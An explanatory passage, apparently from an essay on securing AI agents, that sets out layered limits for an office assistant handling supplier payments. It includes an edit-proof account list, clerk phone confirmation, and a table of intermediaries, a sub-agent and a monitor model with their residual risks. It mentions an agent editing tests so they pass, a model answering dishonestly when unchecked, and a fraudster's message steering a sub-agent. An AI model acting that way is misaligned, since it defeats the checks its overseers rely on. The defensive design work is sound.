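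A test suite is weaker because it covers only the cases someone thought to include. The agent also must not be able to edit the tests, or it could change them to pass. But testing the finished program can catch faults that approving its parts separately would miss, as in the sepsis experiment.

Other properties have no such check. Software has no general way to tell whether a summary has left out the most important point, whether advice is sound or whether a model will answer honestly when nobody checks. In other cases the evidence is outside the message, so examining the fraudster's email, for example, can't reveal who owns the bank account.

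### The office assistant with limits

The firm could combine the three approaches. Its finance department would keep a list, which no agent can edit, of confirmed supplier accounts, and the payment software would refuse to pay any account not on it. The sub-agent could still read the fraudster's details on the shared drive and request the payment, but the payment would not go out until a clerk had confirmed the account with the supplier by phone. A supplier that really had changed banks would also have to wait for that call.

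| Intermediary | What its approval should cover | Limit | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail connector | Delivering messages unaltered | The agent that reads mail can't make payments or send files | A false message persuades the manager herself |
| File-sharing service | Storing files for named recipients | Uploads go only to folders on a list | A permitted recipient passes a file on |
| File tool | Returning files as somebody saved them | Read-only access to one folder for ten minutes | The file contains false information |
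| Sub-agent | Preparing one month's payments | Confirmed accounts only, with a cap on each payment | It pays a real supplier too much |
| Monitor model | Flagging payments that look wrong | It can stop a payment but can't add an account | It misses an inflated invoice |
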